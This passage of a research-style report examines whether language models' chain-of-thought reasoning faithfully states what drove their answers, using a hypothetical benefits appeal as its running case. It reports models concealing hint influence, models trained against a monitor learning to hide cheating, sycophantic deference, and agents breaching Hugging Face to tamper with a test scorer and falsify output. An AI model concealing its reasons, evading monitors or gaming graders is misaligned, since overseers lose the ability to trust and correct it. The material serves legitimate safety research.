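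The models often picked the favoured position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning text never mentioned the position of the answers. It contained a detailed justification for whichever option the model had picked, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study justified choosing the stockings on the right.

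These models are old and the bias was artificial, but the design is still useful because the researcher knows what changed between the two versions. A benefits agency can use the same design by changing the order of the exhibits in an appeal, which should not affect the outcome.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Turpin's team changed the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead altered reasoning that a model had already written and checked whether the answer changed. Their main model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

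In their simplest test, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short. They gave the model none of its reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for a final answer each time. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after five, the last four sentences probably contributed nothing to it.

In another test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and had the model rewrite everything after it. In one algebra question, 30 per cent of an invented people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The wrong answer is good evidence that the model was using its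 stated reasoning.

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, probably because the model didn't need the text for the easy science questions. On the easiest set, it scored 96 per cent with or without reasoning, while on algebra the reasoning raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent.

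If this is right, better models may produce less faithful reasoning on the same task, because they can do more of the task without written steps. Lanham and colleagues found some evidence for this. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. An agency that switches to a more capable drafting tool should therefore repeat its tests, since routine appeals that once required written steps may no longer require them.

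Some of Lanham and colleagues' results support the view that the content of the stated reasoning affects the answer. They replaced the words with rows of dots and found that the dots did not raise accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only by giving a model more computation before it answers. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which dots did help some models, particularly after special training. Accuracy stayed about the same when a second model paraphrased the reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that the wording contains hidden information, like a code, that people can't see.

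Cutting or corrupting a model's stated reasoning can show that the model uses it, but cannot reveal a cause the reasoning leaves out. The model's answer could depend on every sentence about Dunn's letter and still be affected by where the letter came in the file. Barez and colleagues add that an altered text may be unlike anything the model would write itself, so the answer may change because the text is unusual. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real process.

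### Hints and the disclosure rate

A researcher can look for omitted causes by planting one. This method, called hint injection, has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

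The disclosure rate is the percentage of answers changed by a hint for which the stated reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Suppose a researcher asks 400 questions, the hint changes 80 answers, and the reasoning mentions this for 20 of them. The disclosure rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25 per cent. In the other 60 of those 80 cases, a reader would get an explanation that omits what changed the answer. The remaining 320 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

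In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Dunn's referee should therefore not take reassurance from a long, careful-looking page.

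Training a model to reason does seem to make it mention the hints more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that ordinary models rarely mentioned them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Part of this difference may not be a failure to disclose, because a model that follows a helpful hint may also have worked out the answer itself. But many of the influences that should worry an agency also point towards the correct answer. If people with short service usually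 lose their appeals, a model that relies on length of service will usually predict the result correctly, and its reasoning may never mention length of service.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues accept this, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

### Tracing the model's internal activity

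All of these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to study what happens in between. The company's researchers identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts and traced how some patterns activate others. They then altered a pattern to check that it affected the output. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the pattern for Texas became active and led to the answer Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

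In this research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 one way but described doing it another way. One path inside the model computed the approximate total while another computed its last digit.

This example is weaker evidence about chains of thought than people often assume, because the model gave its explanation after it had already answered. A trigonometry problem from the same research is a better test.

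The prompt included a calculation that the model couldn't do in its head and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including an intermediate value of 0.8, and arrived at 4. Tracing its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented that value as though it had come from the original calculation. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the internal activity matched the written steps.

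This seems to conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding that reasoning mattered more on harder questions. Both findings could hold if a model can skip the steps of a problem it finds very easy and may invent the steps of one it can't solve. Its stated reasoning would then be most faithful on problems that it can solve only by writing the steps down. This is a guess from a few experiments, but it suggests that an agency should separately test the appeals a model finds very easy and those it can't resolve.

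Tracing is far too slow for routine use. Anthropic reported that understanding the activity behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The transcript of Dunn's hearing would run to thousands of words. Anthropic also reported that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Only two of the models Chen's team tested were trained to reason at length. Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such models matter for public bodies, which can run them on their own computers. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

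Across the 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer, the disclosure rate was 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3 and 81 per cent.

The rate also depended heavily on what the hint was.

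| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models disclosed rule-breaking more often than deference, although deference is the more likely problem in adjudication. Dunn's file is unlikely to contain a stolen answer, but it certainly contains the agency's original refusal of her claim. If a drafting tool gave that refusal too much weight, its error would be closer to the deference in the top two rows than to the rule-breaking in the bottom two.

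The disclosure rate doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Two models in Young's study, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, had similar disclosure rates of 73.1 and 68.3 per cent, but hints changed about 20 per cent of MiniMax's answers and about 45 per cent of Qwen's. Together, these rates imply that hints influenced roughly 5 in every 100 of MiniMax's hinted answers without the model disclosing it, compared with 14 of Qwen's. An agency choosing between them should give more weight to these last two figures.

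Young's results may not show progress since 2025, because the disclosure rates measured for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely between studies. Chen's team measured 39 per cent, Chua and Evans 59 and Young 74.8. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on the judge. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which read each text and decided whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent on the same cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. A supplier could therefore use the same text to report either almost perfect disclosure or a serious problem. An agency that asks for a disclosure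 rate must also ask for the hints and the judge's instructions.

### Reasoning that the reader never sees

Many systems keep the reasoning text separate from the answer. Dunn would receive only the answer, as her decision letter, and the referee might see only that letter too. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compares the reasoning text with the answer in 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

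| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

The gap between reasoning and answers was widest in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but in none of its 819 answers. When Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning, it usually mentioned it in its answer too.

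These figures come from crude keyword searches. The searches counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" as acknowledgement, though all three can appear in ordinary reasoning about a science question. A model might also mention the professor only to disagree, then choose the professor's answer for some other reason. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword by accident. The 55.4 per cent may therefore be too high, although accidental matches could hardly explain a model whose answers never mention the hint.

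An answer that omits the hint is not necessarily deceptive, since people also leave most of their working out of a letter. But an agency should store the reasoning text along with the draft, because an auditor who saw only the draft would miss more than half of the influences the model had stated.

### Tests of single steps, and the leading models

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, refined the older method of corrupting the reasoning text. They changed one step, cut everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer over its nearest rival fell. The score is the fall as a share of the original lead, so a drop from 4 to 1 gives (4 − 1) ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. A negative score means that the correct answer's lead grew after the change.

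This happened with Gemma, a small Google model, on a set of logic puzzles. Gemma got 99 per cent of them right but scored minus 52.5. Meta's Llama scored 84.3 on the same puzzles, so models that write similar reasoning can differ greatly in whether they use it. Ye and colleagues found that the last 15 to 30 per cent of the reasoning generally had little or negative effect on the answer. All three models they tested were small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and these proportions may not hold for larger ones.

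OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra measured monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a given behaviour from the model's reasoning text. It found a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that the related evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Monitorability and disclosure rates could move in different directions, but the result does not support the hope that reasoning text will become more revealing as models improve.

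OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how OpenAI will grade or reward it. The measure covers only what the model writes, so it would miss cases where a model took the grading into account without writing about it.

### Why training can produce the gap

Developers reward models for correct answers and for text that people like. They seldom reward a model for accurately describing how it reached an answer, and they usually couldn't, because nobody knows what the accurate description would be.

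Adding 36 and 59 is the simplest example of the problem. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. On this account, training produced separate skills for adding and for explaining addition, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can widen the gap. The developer has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever patterns led to a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that copies a leaked answer and writes an irrelevant derivation gets the same reward as one that admits to copying. Chen's team found that models that learned to exploit hints through this kind of training mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time, as Young reports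 in *Lie to Me*.

People's ratings put a different pressure on models' explanations, because a rater can tell whether an explanation is clear and convincing but not whether it matches what happened inside the model. Lanham and colleagues say ratings might also push models to disguise reasoning that raters would dislike. Young offers a similar hypothesis for why models' reasoning and answers differ. The model may learn to keep the hint in its reasoning because it is useful there, but leave it out of the answer because it would look suspicious. Nobody has confirmed this, but comparing copies of one model that differ only in what the developer rewarded could help test it.

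Developers could reward good reasoning text, but this can backfire. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when a monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Anthropic (2025) says in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it still does not train on the model's chain of thought. This avoids teaching the model to disguise its reasoning, but also gives up the chance to reward accuracy.

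Planted hints partly solve this problem, because the developer knows the hint is there and can reward the model for disclosing it. However, the model may learn to disclose only planted hints. Attempts to train models to reason faithfully have had partial success so far, but on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible explanations that did not describe what caused their answers.

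Part of the gap may come from how models compute rather than from rewards. A language model performs many computations at once, but text presents steps in sequence. To divide 24 by 3, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, use the multiplication table and calculate, then write a single step-by-step account. Models also take shortcuts. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, review research on two-step questions, like the one about Dallas, and find that models often go straight from the subject to the answer through a learned association. If such a model then wrote down an intermediate step, that step would be true, and perhaps helpful, but the model would not have used it to reach the answer.

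Barez and colleagues suspect that this mismatch will persist however developers train their models. They concede that much of the evidence comes from small models, and under their own definition a text can be faithful without mentioning every parallel computation. The mismatch makes omissions likely, but the text could still include the few factors that decided a case.

### Whether this asks too much

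Judges also leave causes out of their explanations, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons why a model's omissions should matter more. First, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often use a model's account without checking it. Second, nobody normally trains people to separate what they say from what they think, but training can do this to a model, even by accident. Third, we can inspect a model's internal activity without wronging anyone, but we can't do the same with a judge's brain.

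The inspection argument is by far the strongest, and it leads to the same conclusion as the comparison with *Morgan* in the previous section. Documents can expose a model's mistakes as well as a person's, if somebody checks them. As for training, Liu and Li's judges could support a biased result with ordinary legal techniques, which they presumably also learned through training.

Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers reasoning text as an explanation should test it and report the results with it. Dunn's agency could do this with its own files. An engineer would run several hundred old appeals several times each, both with the agency's original refusal in the file and with every trace of it removed. Where the refusal consistently changed the draft, a reader would check the reasoning text for any acknowledgment of that effect.

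This would give the agency a disclosure rate for an influence it has good reason to worry about. Even if that rate were high, the model might still omit other influences. The agency would have to repeat the test for length of service, nationality, the order of the exhibits and anything else it suspected, and it would learn nothing about causes no one had thought of.

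## The view that incomplete stated reasoning is still useful

An engineer who reruns Ruth Dunn's file without the agency's original refusal is testing for an influence that somebody already suspected, but reading the model's pages of reasoning might reveal an unsuspected one. If the model writes on one page in fifty that supervisors at large firms can usually be believed, the agency has found a bias it would not have thought to test for. That finding is useful even though the pages leave out a great deal else.

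Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make this case for AI safety in general in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, but they want developers to use it anyway, through a monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning text and flags anything suspicious for someone to block or examine. Models have written many things that a monitor could flag. For example, a model obeying instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page may write something like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

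A bad reason on a page of stated reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that there is no problem. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about safety. An agency could therefore use the pages to choose which drafts to investigate, but not to clear the rest.

### Why a model might have to write its reasoning down

When a task takes enough consecutive steps, a language model has to do part of the work in writing. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads it, so the text serves as working memory. Because the model learned from human writing, it usually gives words their ordinary meanings, so people can follow what it writes.

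Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a less dependable basis for monitoring than a need to do so.

The argument from necessity applies well to dangers that take long planning, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, but less well to adjudication. A model can expect more notice from warehouse workers than from office staff without any planning, and if its text mentions Dunn's job at all, it does so only out of habit. Most of the influences that should worry a benefits agency also require no planning.

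Habits can change between versions of a model, and training pressure can make reasoning text less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors. Researchers are exploring designs that let a model reason at length in its internal states, which would also weaken the argument from necessity.

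Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing reasoning text to users, because developers might then come under legal or reputational pressure to train the text to look safe. The agency could avoid some of that pressure by keeping the raw pages for auditors and for any court that hears a challenge, rather than sending Dunn hers along with her letter. It would still owe her proper reasons in the letter.

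### How to measure monitorability

Faithfulness is hard to check because it compares the text with the process that produced the answer, which nobody can fully observe. Monitorability is much easier to check because it compares a reader's prediction with what the model did. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) measure monitorability by recall, the share of affected answers that the monitor flags, and by the false alarm rate, the share of unaffected answers that it flags.

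Suppose the agency has 1,000 drafts and knows from reruns that its original refusal changed 100 of them. A monitor reads all the pages and flags 70 of those 100, along with 45 of the other 900. Its recall is 70 per cent and its false alarm rate is 5 per cent. Hase and Potts combine the two in a score called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)) = √(0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.82

Accuracy would be misleading here, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 900 of the 1,000 drafts. Its G-mean would be zero, as would that of a monitor that flagged everything. Hase and Potts also score a monitor that sees the answer but not the reasoning, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the reasoning contributes.

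A text can score well on this measure and still be unfaithful. It might mention the original refusal whenever the refusal made a difference, while the rest of its argument is made up. A faithful text can also score badly if the model records its real reasoning in shorthand that nobody can read. Like a disclosure rate, the score also depends on who reads the text, so a supplier that advertises a "monitorable" model should say which monitor it means and what that monitor can detect.

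These measurements require runs in which somebody already knows what influenced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier substitute: a language model rates the text for legibility (roughly, how easy it is to follow) and coverage (roughly, how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). A fluent rationalisation could score well on both, so these ratings are better for noticing that a new version of a model writes less clearly than for deciding whether to believe what it writes.

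### Why an omission need not make the reasoning false

Barez and colleagues count a text as faithful only if it discloses every factor critical to the result. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that this treats an incomplete account as a false one. A model performs many computations at once, so any readable account has to leave some out. If the missing date and the order of the exhibits both contributed to Dunn's refusal, a page that mentions only the date is incomplete but may still be accurate about the date.

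They first repeated the usual hint test on three small models. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the model's stated reasoning did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on this supposedly unfaithful reasoning.

One test replaced the whole text of a model's reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the text. In many settings this happened with more than 20 per cent of the texts, and in one setting with 60 per cent. Another test retrained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. The two tests ranked the models differently, with Google's Gemma doing better on the first and worse on the second. This is a reason not to rely on any one test of faithfulness,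 including the hint test.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept those in which the hint had changed the answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention it. With n such responses, of which c mention the hint, the probability for one question is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

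C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma's figure was close to 90 per cent for 16 responses, while the other two models' figures stayed below 50 per cent. Extra responses hardly helped when the hint was in data attached to the question or consisted of black squares beside the favoured options.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning every time and that the text only sometimes included it, but the rise alone cannot establish this. If each response has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 per cent, whether or not the hint influenced the others. Zaman and Srivastava concede that the measure cannot establish whether the hint shaped the reasoning on an individual question. They argue that random disclosure would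 have risen similarly for every kind of hint, but it would barely rise for a hint that the models almost never mention.

The method is still useful to an agency, which could generate sixteen drafts of Dunn's decision instead of one and read them all. If three of them defer to the agency's original refusal, that deference is worth testing properly, even if it doesn't appear in the draft the referee signed.

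Their last experiment asked whether a hint can work through a text that never mentions it. Applied to Dunn's file, with the original refusal as the hint, it would go as follows:

1. Remove the original refusal from the file, let the model write its reasoning, and record the probability that it refuses the benefit. Say this is 30 per cent.
2. Put the original refusal back, but keep the reasoning from step 1. If the probability rises to 45 per cent, the direct effect is 15 points.
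3. Remove the original refusal again, and supply the reasoning that the model wrote when the refusal was in the file. If the probability is now 50 per cent, the indirect effect, which works through the reasoning, is 20 points.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models and on every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when attached data gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was the black squares. Results for two bigger models were less uniform, and in one of them, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning steered the model away from the answer hinted at in the attached data.

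This is good evidence against the idea that unacknowledged influences always bypass the text, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. If the original refusal led the model to argue against Dunn's message, and that argument then moved the draft towards refusal, the text was a real cause of the result, but a reader could not know where the argument came from. Zaman and Srivastava's narrower claim, that silence about a hint does not prove the rest of the text false, still holds.

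Their figures are also rough, because the language model that checked for mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the texts it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it found only 31 per cent of the texts that did. They repeated the first two tests on texts containing none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Easy cases and hard ones

Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is largely a matter of how hard the question is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, they counted the text as load-bearing. If the answer was still right, the model had either ignored the error or corrected it. The table gives the share of planted errors that led to a wrong answer.

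| Type of question | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic and professional subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the question. Altered numbers spoiled 3.9 per cent of Gemma's answers in school maths but 64.5 per cent in a set of hard arithmetic problems. Across academic subjects with the same multiple-choice format, the share ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in a test of global facts. The DeepSeek model, which had special training in reasoning, resisted errors on all three types of question and did not follow the pattern neatly.

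The figures for the hard puzzles are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and put Gemma's share at 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent from the automatic labels. Their figure was still above the 15 per cent they found for academic subjects. All three models were small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

An appeal filed two months late is easy for almost any model to decide, because it only has to compare two dates. The page of reasoning that accompanies the refusal then has no effect on the decision. The page may still be accurate, as Jia and Mu point out, because their test measures only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's computation. But neither an error on the page nor the absence of errors would show whether the refusal was right. If most of an agency's appeals are routine, most of its stored pages will be like this, and the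 proportion will grow as it buys better models.

The agency can sort its files by asking the model several times for a result on each appeal, without any reasoning. If the results nearly always match the draft, the written reasoning probably contributed little. If they vary, it deserves a close reading. In a maths test, an easy question is one that the model gets right, but consistent results on an appeal may still be wrong. A model that refuses Dunn instantly every time may have found her case easy, or it may be prejudiced against people with short service, and the agency cannot tell which from this test. For such files, it has to compare results between similar claimants and rerun appeals with details changed.

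Jia and Mu also see a problem with hard cases, where the model follows a bad step to the end, so a monitor has little time to intervene. This is serious for a system that acts as it goes along, but nobody loses any benefit until a referee signs Dunn's draft. A referee with ten minutes should start at the top of the page, because 33.5 per cent of the errors planted early in Gemma's reasoning led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5 per cent of those planted late.

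### Training models to disclose what influenced them

A model that learns to disclose planted hints may disclose nothing else. Hase and Potts tried to teach the more general skill of writing text from which a reader can predict what the model would do in a different situation. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, works like this:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion, and the same question without the cue.
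2. A second model reads the first answer and its reasoning, and predicts what the answer was without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the second model gets it right, or gives up after ten attempts.
4. Training rewards the texts that led to correct predictions and penalises those that misled the second model.

In one example, a woman who ate a doughnut her husband was saving asks whether this was wrong and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her, saying that taking the doughnut was rude but minor. After training, it first reasoned that she was in the wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still agreed with her. The training doesn't stop the deference, but if an agency's drafting tool wrote that it was adjusting a draft to align with the original refusal, the agency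 would know which drafts to redo.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the monitor's recall from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Across four sets of questions, one of them legal, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. Prompt instructions achieved much less, even when they described the test. The largest Qwen model's score also rose from 35 to 70 per cent on kinds of cue that were absent from its training, so it had not merely memorised the planted cues. Training lowered the models' accuracy by a point or two.

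It hardly helped with cues that argue against an answer. The G-mean rose from 53 to 57 per cent for these cues, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer. This is strange, because every question had only two options, so a cue against one was in effect a cue for the other. Benefit files contain many negative cues, such as a caseworker's remark that a claimant's account is unreliable, and an agency that tested its tool only with positive cues would get an overly favourable result.

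Hase and Potts also trained models to make their answers to related questions predictable, such as when "most" in a question is changed to "least". The second model's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on legal questions that gain came from changes in the answers rather than better reasoning text.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Other researchers look for unfaithful text by examining a model's internal state. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a technique called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It lists the words that the internal state disposes the model to produce. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to build a detector called VERITAS.

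They took pairs of texts that answered the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and divided each text into five stages. For every stage and layer, they found the words that best separated the two kinds. Faithful texts were associated with words about the material and its assessment, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then labelled new texts based on how strongly the separating words appeared, where they appeared and how the pattern changed.

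VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of about 74 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best alternative reached about 65 per cent, and language models that only read the text did little better than guessing. Suppose the agency has 1,000 pages, 100 of them unfaithful, and a detector that correctly classifies three-quarters of each kind. It will flag 75 unfaithful pages and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flags will be wrong.

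There are two further reasons to be cautious about VERITAS. First, it did best, at 85 to 88 per cent, on a benchmark that counts a text as faithful if it discloses a planted hint, the standard that Zaman and Srivastava reject. Second, it seldom measures activity inside the model that wrote the text. Wang and colleagues fed the texts, most of them written by other models, to a small Qwen or Llama model and recorded that model's internal activity. An agency could therefore use the method even if its supplier kept the drafting model closed, but it would be measuring how one model responds to another's writing.

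*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct tool from Anthropic. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the state from that description. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the state. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was taking a test but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

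The descriptions can also include traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor might learn from them that the drafting tool had guessed Dunn's nationality, but not whether the guess affected the draft. Training rewards a description for making reconstruction possible, not directly for being true, so an auditor has to check it in the same way as a chain of thought. Lindsey, who set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, argues that because reasoning text may become less informative, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

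### Motives in the records of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Investigators had to rely on the agents' reasoning text. OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought.

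The agents' actions alone could have had several motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. The paper also concludes that the agents were rarely trying to deceive people. Even if it was incomplete, the agents' reasoning revealed more about their motives than a log of commands could have.

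The investigators had too many transcripts to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lying in its analysis, but wrote in their report that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred" (quoted in Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).

Gullibility was a more immediate problem than lying. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. A model reading Dunn's page for the agency might be as easily persuaded that the missing date settled everything. The agency could measure this by slipping in pages from drafts it knows the original refusal changed and counting how many the model flags.

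The number of agents who gave the same motive adds less confidence than it seems to, because they had been exchanging messages and some may have picked up the motive from others. Agents had also deliberately falsified output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases Greenblatt describes were obvious tests. OpenAI had limited the investigation almost entirely to a single week.

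An accurate record of the agents' goals would still not explain why they had those goals. METR says outside experts need to be able to run the models and analyse their training data to find out, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Similarly, a benefits agency that finds a suspicious reason in its stored pages can test that reason only if it can still run the version of the model that wrote them. The supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time Dunn's appeal reaches a court.

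## Whether AI evaluators state the real grounds of their verdicts

Hint tests change one detail of a quiz question that has a right answer. When models grade work, screen applicants or refuse requests, there is often no answer key, and either verdict can come with a plausible reason.

### Labels that change the winner

AI developers often have a language model decide which of two texts is better and give a short reason. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models each make 1,000 such comparisons between two summaries of the same document. One language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92 to be.

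The researchers then varied only the labels. The table gives the number of times out of 1,000 that each model preferred the first summary.

| AI judge | No labels | First labelled as a language model's, second as older software's | Those labels swapped | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
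| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels changed the verdicts a great deal, but a simple preference for language models doesn't explain the change. If it did, swapping the labels should have made the models favor the second summary, yet all five still preferred the first by at least three to one. Perhaps the presence of any label changed how the models compared the pair, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

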